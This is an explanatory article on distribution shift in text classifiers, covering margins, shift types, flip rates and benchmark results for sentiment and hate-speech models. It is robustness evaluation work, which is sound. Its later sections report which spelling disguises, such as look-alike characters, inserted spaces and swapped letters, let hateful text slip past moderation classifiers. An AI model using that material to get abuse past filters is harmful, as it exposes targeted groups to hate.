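# Distribution shift in text classification: how small surface changes to inputs can flip model decisions

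## Text classifiers, their decisions and what it means for inputs to shift

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. For product reviews, the labels are usually positive and negative, sometimes with neutral. For comments on a public site, they may be offensive and not offensive. The label usually triggers an action. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a live service that detects harmful text and images, lists uses for a result such as filtering content, sending a request to review and intervening with an account.

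Text classifiers sometimes change their decisions for no reason a reader would accept. A review's label can switch from positive to negative because someone types "grate" for "great" or puts the same complaint in blunter words. Researchers often discuss such mistakes under the heading of distribution shift, which means a difference between the texts and labels a model was trained on and those that occur in use. These mistakes are related to distribution shift but are not the same thing, and some vocabulary is needed to distinguish them.

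### From a review to a label

Take an invented review: "Screen is great, battery is ok." A typical sentiment classifier handles it in three steps, which Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a page of an online course on language models, lists as preprocessing, a pass through the model and postprocessing. In preprocessing, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, and a misspelt word often breaks into different pieces from the correct one) and replaces each token with a number. The model turns that sequence of numbers into one score per label. The scores can be of any size, so postprocessing converts them into probabilities that add up to one, with a formula called softmax:

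P(k) = e^(u_k) / Σ_j e^(u_j)

Here u_k is the score for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. If the review scores 1.2 for positive and 0.4 for negative, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) distinguishes a soft classifier, which returns a probability, from a hard one, which returns a label, usually by applying a threshold to an underlying number. With two labels, picking the more likely one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, and the review is labelled positive.

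The margin is the gap in probability between the model's first and second choice of label, here 0.38. If the reviewer types "grate" and the scores move to 0.5 and 0.7, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55, and the label becomes negative. Small changes in the scores are enough to flip the label because the original gap between them was only 0.8. By contrast, one of Hugging Face's examples, "I hate this so much!", gets a probability of 0.9995 for negative. An edit would have to close a gap of about 7.5 between the scores to reverse that label.

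Some evidence suggests that decisions with small margins are the most likely to change. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured how often a language model's answers change when engineers turn on features in the software that runs it, features that in theory should not affect the output. The 10% of items with the smallest margins accounted for 70% of the changed answers. However, output length predicted the changes almost as well as margin did, so it is unclear how much of this applies to a classifier that returns a single word.

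Many systems use more than one threshold. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) built a moderation pipeline where a model gives each post a hate score. Posts below 0.031 go through, posts above 0.80 are flagged, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The researchers chose these thresholds on 738 clean English examples to minimize human review while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested the same content rewritten as a mixture of Tamil and English. The action changed for 26.5% of 3,017 pairs of original and rewritten posts, and the share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%.

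The margin can be misleading in a system like this. A post with a hate probability of 0.02 has a margin of 0.96, which looks very safe, but a rise in that probability to 0.04 sends the post to review. The relevant measure is the distance between the probability and the nearest threshold.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples of one task. *xList-Hate* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, uses a common design in which a small extra layer, the classification head, takes the model's internal representation of the text and outputs only a score for each label, in this case hate and non-hate.

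A prompted model is a general large language model that someone asks for a label ("Is this review positive or negative?") without training it on the task. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and the label is whatever word it generates. If the provider reveals the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", an operator can compare them to see the margin. Otherwise, the operator sees only the answer. The wording of the question is also part of the input, so changing it can change the output.

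Prompted models can also vary from run to run. Teaching notes from Northeastern University give a softmax formula that divides each score by a number t, the temperature, before the model draws its next token. At a low temperature the model nearly always draws the most likely token, but at a higher one it can give the same review different labels on two runs. *Exact on Paper* also recorded answers that changed after the software was restarted or the same requests were reordered. A label change after an edit is therefore not always caused by the edit, and checking requires running the unedited text twice.

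Neither fine-tuned nor prompted models are reliably more accurate. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, found that fine-tuned models were more accurate on Turkish shop reviews with three labels, largely because the prompted models labelled neutral reviews as positive or negative. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but that the fine-tuned models beat most of them on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Both papers compare accuracy on unedited texts, and the more accurate model can still be less stable under small edits.

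### What can shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that a text x occurs with the label y. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between training and use.

Taken literally, this lets in far too much. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on the subject, gives the example of a two-label task in which the label probabilities trade places. Only the distribution has changed, but the new task contradicts the old one, and nobody could expect a model to cope. Researchers therefore split the joint distribution into parts and ask which part moved:

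P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) describes which texts arrive, P(y) describes how common each label is, P(y | x) describes which label a given text should get, and P(x | y) describes what texts with a given label look like.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The classifier receives different texts, but the correct label for any particular text is the same as before. González and colleagues produced this shift in sentiment classification by changing the mix of book and electronics reviews from Amazon between training and testing. The Tamil-English posts in the moderation pipeline above are an example from offensive-language classification, since the model was trained on English posts and the rewritten posts kept their original labels.

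In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a faulty batch of kettles might triple the number of complaints a shop receives without much changing how they are worded. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that 0.16% of posts on Nigerian Twitter are hateful, compared with 31% in English hate-speech datasets. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (both figures invented). On data that is 31% hateful, 89% of its flags are correct. At 0.16%, fewer than 3% are correct, even though the classifier treats each post the same way. The real difference between those datasets and Nigerian Twitter surely includes wording too, so it is not purely label shift.

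González and colleagues point out that label shift generally changes P(y | x), even though no word has changed its meaning. For example, a lukewarm phrase might be twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, a review with that phrase is positive with probability 2/3. If only a fifth are, the probability falls to 1/3, and the better guess for the same text is now negative. The best label for a text near the threshold therefore depends on the proportion of positive reviews among the inputs.

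In concept shift, P(y | x) changes because people have changed what the label means or how they apply it. For example, a shop may start counting three-star reviews as negative instead of positive, which gives the same words a new correct label. González and colleagues treat this kind of moved cut-off as a change in the concept of "being positive". The 2021 thesis gives an example from toxicity detection. "Queer" has long served as an insult, but some of the people it targeted have reclaimed it, and without knowing who is speaking, even human annotators can struggle to tell whether a sentence is toxic.

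Sometimes the correct label for an input changes because the labeling guidelines change. *Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling* (Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon changed its guidelines for judging search results, so that clothes one size or age band away from the request went from "irrelevant" to "substitute". A classifier that still labels these items "irrelevant" is now wrong, even though its decisions are stable. González and colleagues see no way for a model to withstand arbitrary changes of this kind without further learning, probably from new labels.

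A real shift can fit more than one of these categories. Roychowdhury and colleagues note that covariate and concept shift can happen together. A site that opens to a new country, for example, will probably get different texts, different proportions of abuse and different ideas of what counts as abuse at the same time.

### Small changes, flips and the opposite failure

A surface change is a small change to spelling, case, punctuation, wording or style. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software tool for making such changes one at a time, catalogues 68 of them, including typos, doubled spaces, title case, different quotation marks and paraphrases. (A few entries hide instructions in the text, and Tran marks those as outside the set of natural changes.)

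A change is label-preserving if human readers would still give the text the same label. This depends on the readers and the label set, so it can't be determined from the type of edit alone. Turning "great" into "good" keeps a review positive but might lower its rating by a star on a five-point scale. Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts kept their meaning. Formatting changes scored 1.00, but word changes scored only 0.74. The judge may have been too strict in places, but anyone who assumes that word swaps are harmless will sometimes count a classifier's correct decision as an error.

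A flip occurs when the model's decision changes after a change to the text that leaves the correct label the same. When there are only two possible labels, every flip means that one of the two decisions was wrong.

The opposite failure is insensitivity, where the classifier's decision stays the same even though the meaning of the input has changed. For example, a classifier may label both "I like this movie" and "I don't like this movie" as positive. One possible cause is a shortcut, a cue that correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same sentence in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* to make the point that a positive label should depend on "like" rather than "movie".

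Testing for insensitivity requires pairs in which the edit changes the correct label. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs harmful samples with minimally edited harmless versions and counts how often the two predictions differ and how often both are correct. The first count alone would credit a model that labeled the harmful version harmless and the harmless version harmful. A classifier that returned "positive" for every text would never flip, but it would fail every one of these pairs. A low number of flips therefore means little unless the classifier has also been tested for insensitivity.

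### Flip rate and accuracy drop

Suppose a shop tests its classifier on 100 reviews with two possible labels, makes a label-preserving edit to each review, and runs them again. The classifier judges 90 correctly before the edit and 88 after it. Between the two runs, 5 reviews went from right to wrong and 3 went from wrong to right, so the edit changed 8 decisions even though the number of correct ones fell by only 2.

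The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original texts minus accuracy on the changed versions. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the decision flips. Write a for the number of pairs that go from right to wrong, b for the number that go from wrong to right, and N for the number of pairs:

accuracy drop = (a − b) / N = (5 − 3) / 100 = 2 percentage points

flip rate = (a + b) / N = (5 + 3) / 100 = 8%

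Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same two identities in *TIVS*, a study of models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. In one of their tests, accuracy on 64 questions stayed the same while four answers changed, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

The accuracy figures alone don't determine the flip rate. With 90 reviews right before the change and 88 right after, the flip rate could be as low as 2%, if two correct decisions became wrong and no others changed. It could also be as high as 22%, if all 10 original errors were corrected and 12 other reviews became wrong. With three labels, the decision on a neutral review can also flip from positive to negative, which doesn't affect accuracy because both decisions are wrong. The short formula for the flip rate therefore holds only for two labels.

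Large numbers of gains and losses do cancel out in practice, though the clearest cases come from neighbouring tasks. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items on a computer screen, and one change of visual style altered 698 of 4,680 predictions. Of these, 378 got worse and 320 got better, and the net change in accuracy was not distinguishable from zero. Tran describes a similar pattern in language models answering multiple-choice questions, where swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

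Even when changed decisions cancel out, they still affect the people whose reviews or comments were reclassified. The flip rate is also easier to measure because it needs no correct labels, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) notes of a similar measure for multiple-choice tests. An operator can compute it on yesterday's traffic, provided the edits don't change the correct label, but it doesn't show which of the two decisions was right.

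### When an edit is evidence of a shift

A distribution describes how often things occur across a whole body of text, so one edited sentence is not a distribution shift. A single review that misspells "great" as "grate" could easily have come from the training data, which presumably had typos of its own. If the classifier gets that review wrong, it might have made the same error without any shift.

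The edit becomes evidence of a shift when edits like it are more common in use than in training. If one training review in fifty contained a typo of this kind, and one in ten does now that customers write on their phones, then P(x) has changed. As long as the typos don't change the correct labels, this is covariate shift. In the 2021 thesis, a "local shift" is one where transforming individual texts turns the old distribution into the new one. Examples include character-level noise, word-level noise and adversarial attacks, where somebody searches for the change on purpose. A test that makes the same edit to every review creates an extreme local shift, since only some of the texts in real traffic will contain the edit.

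The flip rate from such a test should therefore be reported with the share of inputs that contain the change. Suppose the 8% above holds for typos that customers actually make. If 2% of incoming reviews contain a typo, typos change about 16 decisions in every 10,000, and if 10% do, they change about 80.

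## Which changes to expect in sentiment text

Customers misspell words, write in dialect, mix praise with complaint and review products that a shop did not stock a year ago. This is ordinary variation, meaning that nobody is trying to change the classifier's decision. Some of these changes affect the classifier far more than others, and typos are among the mildest.

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made 17 kinds of edit to sentences from SST-2 and ran eight models on the results. SST-2 is a public dataset of about 11,000 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

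### How FLUKE tests an edit

The researchers asked GPT-4o to make one kind of edit at a time and threw out results that changed more characters than expected. In a first round of human checks, four annotators per sentence judged whether the edit was of the intended kind and whether the text was still fluent. They accepted 93% of rewrites into casual English, but only half of the edits that put in a word with a prefix or suffix. In a second round, annotators labelled the edited sentences without knowing the original labels, and the researchers dropped those labelled neutral. About 100 pairs remained for most kinds of edit.

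The researchers found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o wrote each kind of edit and how stable its decisions were under that edit. This matters because GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and writing the edits might have given it an advantage.

Three of the eight models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) were classifiers fine-tuned on SST-2's training sentences. The other five (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1) were prompted, and none is newer than GPT-5.

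The score counts every change in correctness, in either direction:

U = (100 / N) Σ |m_i − o_i|

Here o_i is 1 if the model labels original sentence i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, m_i is the same for the edited sentence, and N is the number of pairs. If there are only two labels and the edit doesn't change the correct one, U is the flip rate as a percentage.

The table gives the sentiment scores. Averaging the published figures within each group of models produces the columns for fine-tuned and prompted models.

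| Edit | Fine-tuned (3 models) | Prompted (5 models) | GPT-5 alone | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Spelling | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Extra word joined by "and" or "or" | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Upper and lower case | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Shorter or longer text | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Old-fashioned word | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Compound word | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
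| Word with a prefix or suffix | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Synonym, related word, idiom or invented word | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Linking word added, changed or removed | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Casual style | 7.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Two people or things swapped | 6.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Names and objects from another region | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Dialect (Singlish) | 9.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
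| Active to passive | 9.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Added opinion word | 15.7 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| Negation | 22.9 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 19.1 |

Each score is based on around 100 pairs, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Over all 17 edits, GPT-5 was the most stable model at 3.6% and Claude 3.5 the least stable at 8.0%, compared with 6.5% for BERT. So choosing a prompted model over a fine-tuned one doesn't guarantee steadier decisions.

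GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a temperature of 1 and the other prompted models at 0, so some of the changes in those two models' answers may be unrelated to the edits. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which also edits SST-2 sentences, reduces this problem by treating a model's answer as a distribution over labels and checking whether the most probable label is correct.

### Spelling, case and punctuation

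The smallest edits in FLUKE add, drop or swap a letter ("fantstic"), change the case of a word ("The pRoFeSsOr") or alter the punctuation and spacing ("so littlemovie"). On average, the predicted sentiment changed in 2.1% of pairs for spelling edits, 2.5% for case and 1.5% for punctuation. GPT-5, T5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had no changes for spelling, but with 100 pairs, the true rate could still be about 3%.

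Most of these typos produce non-words, and the intended word is easy to recover. The low scores may not carry over to slips that produce a different real word, such as "grate" for "great". Such slips are common in some kinds of input. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists errors from speech-to-text software and scanned documents among the noise that models have to handle, and a speech recogniser normally outputs real words even when they are wrong.

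Heavier misspelling does little damage to the accuracy of the larger prompted models. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad test of GPT models, includes a version of SST-2 with a misspelling rate of 0.2, or about one word in five. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on these sentences. One sentence, with 5 of its 19 words misspelt, calls the film a "refreshinly serius look at yung women". Grok 3 still labelled 94.5% of the misspelt sentences correctly, Gemini 2.0 Flash 93.6%, ChatGPT-4o 92.9% and DeepSeek's chat model 92.0%.

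The results table in *aiXamine* has no accuracy for the unedited sentences, so the exact accuracy drop is unknown. Misspelling lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points for Grok 3 and 8 for the DeepSeek model, which would be the drops if both models had classified every original sentence correctly.

Some smaller models did much worse. Qwen2.5-14B reached 67.4% on the misspelt sentences, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained on reasoning samples from DeepSeek R1 reached 24.2%. Random guessing between two labels would get about 50%, so trouble reading misspelt words can't fully explain the lower score. The model probably failed to return a usable label for many sentences. Deniz and colleagues check answers for refusals and off-topic text, and anyone who runs a prompted classifier should count such answers separately from wrong labels.

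### Synonyms and rearranged sentences

A writer can also replace a word with a synonym, as when "a somewhat tedious film" becomes "a somewhat dull film". FLUKE has no separate score for synonyms. It groups them with broader and narrower terms, idioms ("they were a real treat" for "they were tasty") and invented words ("The bowl had a vibble"), and the whole category averages 4.1%. An operator would have to test synonyms separately to measure their effect.

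With only two labels, small differences in strength between synonyms rarely matter. For example, "tedious" and "dull" are both clearly negative. FLUKE's annotators also had a chance to catch edits that reversed a text's sentiment.

Rearranging a sentence changed more decisions than replacing a word. In an invented example, the active-to-passive edit turns "Clumsy jokes ruin the film" into "The film is ruined by clumsy jokes". This edit keeps every word that carries the opinion, yet it changed the decision for 6.8% of pairs, more than three times the rate for spelling edits. The rate was 9% for BERT and T5, 10% for GPT-2 and Claude 3.5, and only 3% for Llama 3.1.

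Otmakhova and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that fluent, grammatical edits usually cause more trouble than corrupted text. The sentiment scores fit that conclusion even when negation, a special case, is left out. A sentiment classifier tested only on random typos will therefore probably look more stable than it is.

The ranking of the edits by effect is specific to sentiment. When the same researchers tested models on picking out names of people, places and organisations, changing the case of letters affected the score by 11.5% on average, presumably because capital letters help to mark names. Changing active to passive had its largest effect, 26.2%, on the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. A team that has tested one classifier therefore can't assume that the same edits will matter for another.

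### Casual style, dialect and place

Making a sentence more casual changes several things at once. For example, FLUKE rewrites "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "It's no fun seeing a kid suffer". The average score for this kind of edit was 5.5%, with BERT and GPT-2 at 9%, GPT-5 at 3% and DeepSeek R1 at 2%.

The dialect test used Singlish, the creole English of Singapore, and annotators from Singapore checked the results. For instance, "He would not say no" became "He dun wan say no." On average, models changed their decision on 6.5% of pairs. BERT and GPT-2 each did so on 9.8%, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5. If BERT's rate held for real customers, about one Singlish review in ten would get a different decision from the same opinion in standard English. But GPT-4o wrote the Singlish sentences, and real Singlish reviews may be easier or harder to classify.

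Another edit replaces names and everyday objects with ones from regions that training data probably under-represents, such as "Dongxin" for "Anna". This shouldn't affect whether a film review is positive, but the average score was 6.0%. Prompted models did worse here than fine-tuned ones, at 7.2% against 4.0%. GPT-4o, which had a perfect score on spelling, changed its decision on 9% of these pairs. A shop with customers in several countries has good reason to test for this, since the errors could fall mainly on one group of reviewers.

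*DecodingTrust* goes further and restyles whole sentences from SST-2. One version swaps individual words for Shakespearean ones. Others paraphrase each sentence in the style of the Bible, Romantic poetry, Shakespeare or a tweet. Each paraphrase comes in two forms. In the first, the paraphrasing model always picks the most probable next word. In the second, it sometimes picks a less probable word, so the result strays further from the original.

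Tweets are the style most likely to appear in a real sentiment system. Deniz and colleagues found that the same four large models correctly labelled 89.0% to 92.3% of the closer tweet versions. Their accuracy was lowest on the looser Biblical paraphrases, at 80.1% to 83.6%. These two sets differ in how closely they paraphrase as well as in style, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a weakness with unusual styles.

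A large part of the problem is that the paraphrases don't always preserve the original sentiment. One original sentence calls a film a "refreshingly serious look at young women", which is clearly praise. A Shakespearean version calls it "a soberly sad look on young women", and a Romantic one ends with "the film's young ladies' view" and gives no verdict. The test still counts only "positive" as correct for both. A model that labels the Shakespearean version negative may be right, so some of the recorded errors are probably not flips. FLUKE's smaller edits and second round of labelling make its figures for casual style and dialect more trustworthy as flip rates.

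### Added opinion words

Reviewers often say something kind about a product they dislike. For example, adding one word to the invented sentence "The film follows two brothers, and the pacing is dreadful" gives "The charming film follows two brothers, and the pacing is dreadful." Most readers would still call the sentence negative.

Adding an opinion word changed model predictions on an average of 14.1% of FLUKE's sentiment pairs. The rate was highest for BERT, at 19%, and lowest for DeepSeek R1, at 10%, with GPT-5 at 11%. Among the sentiment edits, FLUKE reports a rate of changed human labels only for negation, so these changes are presumably flips, where the prediction changed but the correct label did not. If so, adding an opinion word is the most disruptive label-preserving edit in the set for both old and new models.

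Film reviews are especially easy to misclassify because they contain opinion words that don't express an opinion of the film. *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (Turney, 2002) describes a five-star review of *The Matrix* whose writer loved how a character's slow way of speaking made him seem "even more evil". The phrase "more evil" has a strongly negative association, which helped push Turney's early classifier towards the wrong decision. Turney explained that a film has events and characters as well as an overall quality, so a good film can be full of unpleasant events, whereas a car with good parts is usually a good car.

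### Negation

FLUKE's negation edits range from a plain "not" to "seldom", "none" and opposites such as "fearless" for "afraid". They produced the highest scores for every model except Llama 3.1, for which added opinion words produced slightly higher scores. The average score for negation was 19.1%, and even GPT-5 scored 16.7%.

Readers should interpret these figures differently from the others, because negation often changes the correct label. "The film is not funny" means the opposite of "The film is funny", but a double negative such as "not unfunny" can leave the sentiment roughly unchanged. The annotators judged that 53% of the negation edits changed the sentiment label.

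If an edit leaves the correct label the same, the model's correctness changes exactly when its decision changes. If the edit reverses the correct label, correctness changes exactly when the decision stays the same, which is insensitivity rather than a flip. The negation score therefore mixes flips with insensitivity.

A classifier that answered "positive" to everything would score 0% on every label-preserving edit in the table and about 53% on negation.

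We can't tell from the score alone how often GPT-5 failed to respond to a negation. Its 16.7% corresponds to 16 pairs out of about 96. The correct decision changed in roughly 51 of the 96 pairs and stayed the same in the other 45. If all 16 errors were failures to change the decision, GPT-5 missed about 31% of the reversals. If none were, it got every reversal right but wrongly changed its decision on about 36% of the other pairs. The true split is probably somewhere in between. The two kinds of error need different fixes, so an operator should report them separately.

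People also find these sentences difficult. The instructions for annotators include "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as an example that leans negative but has a vague sentiment. Annotators agreed moderately on the negated sentences, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers consider this measure an imperfect fit because the set of annotators varied. Some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings of sentences near the boundary between positive and negative.

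Bigger models don't seem to solve the problem. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school arithmetic problems, where an edit could also change the correct answer. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cut the spelling score from 10% to 2%, but the negation score only from 22% to 17%. At 405 billion, the scores were 2% and 18%. The researchers also told GPT-5 what kind of edit each text had undergone, but its negation score on sentiment didn't change.

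### A different product

The subject of the reviews can also change, as when a shop starts selling a new kind of product. The vocabulary then changes, and the same word may express a different sentiment. In Turney's classic example, "unpredictable" is a complaint in "unpredictable steering" but can be praise in "unpredictable plot". *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, a later paper, repeats the example but says more cautiously that the word could be positive or neutral for a plot.

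For this reason, Turney's classifier looked at pairs of words. It pulled out two-word phrases containing an adjective or adverb and used a search engine to count how often each phrase appeared within ten words of "excellent" and of "poor":

SO(phrase) = log₂ [ hits(phrase near "excellent") × hits("poor") / ( hits(phrase near "poor") × hits("excellent") ) ]

SO stands for semantic orientation, and hits is the number of matching pages. The score is positive when a phrase appears alongside "excellent" more often than alongside "poor", after adjusting for how common those two words are. The classifier labelled a review "recommended" if the average score of its phrases was above zero.

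A method that used no labelled training reviews correctly classified 84% of car reviews, 80% of bank reviews, 71% of travel reviews and 66% of film reviews in a set of 410. Because the method wasn't trained on reviews of one product and tested on another, these historical figures don't measure a drop in accuracy between products. They suggest that opinion words indicate the reviewer's verdict more reliably for some products than for others.

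A modern classifier reads the whole sentence, so it is more likely to tell the two senses of "unpredictable" apart. It can still go wrong if its training reviews were all about films. This is mainly covariate shift, because "The steering is unpredictable" was always a negative sentence, but the training data had no sentences like it. The meaning of "unpredictable" seems to have changed only when the word is taken on its own.

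Chawla, Singh and Drori (2021), in *Quantifying and Alleviating Distribution Shifts in Foundation Models on Review Classification*, trained models including BERT, T5 and Jurassic-1 on reviews from one industry or product sector and tested them on reviews from another. Accuracy dropped by 20% to 40%. These are older fine-tuned models, and the range may not apply to a prompted model, because its training data isn't limited to one product.

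A new kind of product deserves more attention than typos, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's 10,000 reviews contain a typo. At the 2.7% average for FLUKE's fine-tuned models, the typos would change about 27 decisions. If 1,000 reviews were instead about a new kind of product, and accuracy on them were 20 percentage points lower, the model would make 200 more errors. Both scenarios are invented, but typos would have to be far more common than reviews of new products to matter more.

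### A different source or year

Reviews of the same kind of thing can be written very differently on two websites. In *Distributionally Robust Classifiers in Sentiment Analysis*, Li, Li and Zhang (2021) trained a BERT-based classifier on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB and tested it on sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. One of their positive examples from IMDB is chatty, recommends the film to young and old, and ends with "Great Camp!!!" A positive example from Rotten Tomatoes praises "a refreshingly different slice of Asian cinema".

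Accuracy was 83.6% on other IMDB reviews and 73.6% on Rotten Tomatoes, a drop of 10 percentage points. This small project trained only the layers on top of BERT, which may be why the classifier was fairly weak even on IMDB. The Rotten Tomatoes texts could also be harder, because a single sentence contains less evidence than a long review. Li and colleagues cite 97.1% accuracy for ALBERT, a relative of BERT, when it is trained and tested on Rotten Tomatoes sentences. These sentences can clearly be classified, although ALBERT's advantage comes partly from being a better model.

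A shift like the one from IMDB to Rotten Tomatoes has no flip rate, because nobody has written the same review for both sites. The only option is to compare accuracy on two different sets of texts, which requires correct labels for both. The operator of a live system therefore can't detect the resulting drop in accuracy just by editing yesterday's reviews and counting changed decisions.

BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, extends the comparison to several sources. For sentiment and toxicity, two of its five language tasks, a model trains on one dataset and is tested on others. The sentiment model trains on Amazon reviews, and its three test sets include DynaSent, which has sentences that people wrote to mislead a sentiment model, and a dataset from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. Using several outside sources guards against generalizing from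 one unrepresentative pair of datasets, such as IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. But the three sentiment sets mix ordinary variation with deliberately difficult text, so an average over them wouldn't predict what happens when a shop adds a new review site.

Language also changes over time. "The ending was mid" is a complaint in recent slang, but a classifier trained on reviews from 2010 would have had little chance to learn that. Chawla and colleagues found accuracy drops of up to 10% for shifts in time, well below those for shifts between products. FLUKE tests the opposite direction by inserting old-fashioned words, as in "He treats her ill" for "He treats her badly", and the average score was 3.5%. New slang may be harder than old vocabulary, since a model's training data can include plenty of old books but no reviews written after its training ended.

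## Which changes to expect in offensive-language text

A filter for abusive comments can miss abuse because the writer misspelt or disguised a word, and it can flag harmless comments because they name a group, quote an insult or use a dialect. Operators need to measure these two errors separately, since a stricter filter usually misses less abuse but flags more harmless comments. Older systems often made both errors. Later language models catch most misspelt abuse, but many still flag harmless comments that contain hostile words.

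Most of the tests below concern hate speech, which is narrower than offensive language. Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic group, or at people for belonging to one. "Plumbers are idiots" is offensive, but it isn't hate speech.

### HateCheck

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of 3,728 short English texts sorted into 29 tests. The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". The researchers made most of the texts from templates with a blank for a group's name, which they filled with each of seven groups in turn.

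Five annotators labelled each text. For 99.4% of the texts, at least four agreed with the intended label, and the researchers dropped the rest. Agreement was this high partly because HateCheck leaves out contested material. For example, it has no test for humour, because the people interviewed and the earlier research disagreed about when a joke is hateful.

The researchers tested four systems that are no longer current. Two were BERT classifiers, one fine-tuned on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat.

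### Misspelt abuse

Five of the tests contain hateful texts with altered spelling. The table shows the percentage that each system correctly labelled hateful, with a row for plainly worded statements of hatred as a comparison. The last column comes from *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), a later study in which Das, Pandey and Mukherjee gave GPT-3.5 a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no answer.

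| Hateful texts | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 | 99.3 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 99.3 |
| Spaces added inside words | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 | 100 |
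| Look-alike characters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 | 100 |

SiftNinja labelled nearly everything harmless. It caught only 7.9% of the plainly worded statements, so the swaps can't be the main reason it scored only 11.3% on statements with swapped letters.

The two BERT classifiers and Perspective scored 10 to 53 percentage points lower on texts with altered spelling than on the plainly worded ones. In sentiment classification, spelling edits changed only about 3% of fine-tuned models' decisions. One likely reason for the difference is that HateCheck's texts average only nine words, which leaves few other clues when a word becomes unreadable.

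These gaps are not flip rates, because the rows contain different sentences. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, and their results show how misleading such a comparison can be. They fine-tuned XLM-T, a multilingual model, on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. In French, it caught 95.2% of hateful texts with look-alike characters but only 82.1% of plainly worded statements of hatred. The look-alike characters presumably didn't make the hatred easier to spot, so the sentences in the first set must have been easier for other reasons.

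By 2023, GPT-3.5 had almost no trouble with any of the five spelling changes in English. Some smaller open models did worse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) studies how the definition in the prompt affects a model's labels, and averages each model's HateCheck errors over several definitions. Llama 3 missed 7.8% of hateful texts with added spaces and 5.9% of those with look-alike characters. Mistral missed 33.0% and 27.0%, and Flan-T5 24.8% and 22.2%. An operator who runs a small model to save money should therefore test it on misspelt abuse.

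Results in other languages were less reliable. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled only 83.5% of hateful Polish texts when spaces between words were missing, and 75.9% of hateful Arabic texts typed in the informal chat alphabet. It gave no usable label for 20.3% of those Arabic texts and labelled only about 4% harmless. Whether the unlabelled texts get through depends on how the operator's software handles them.

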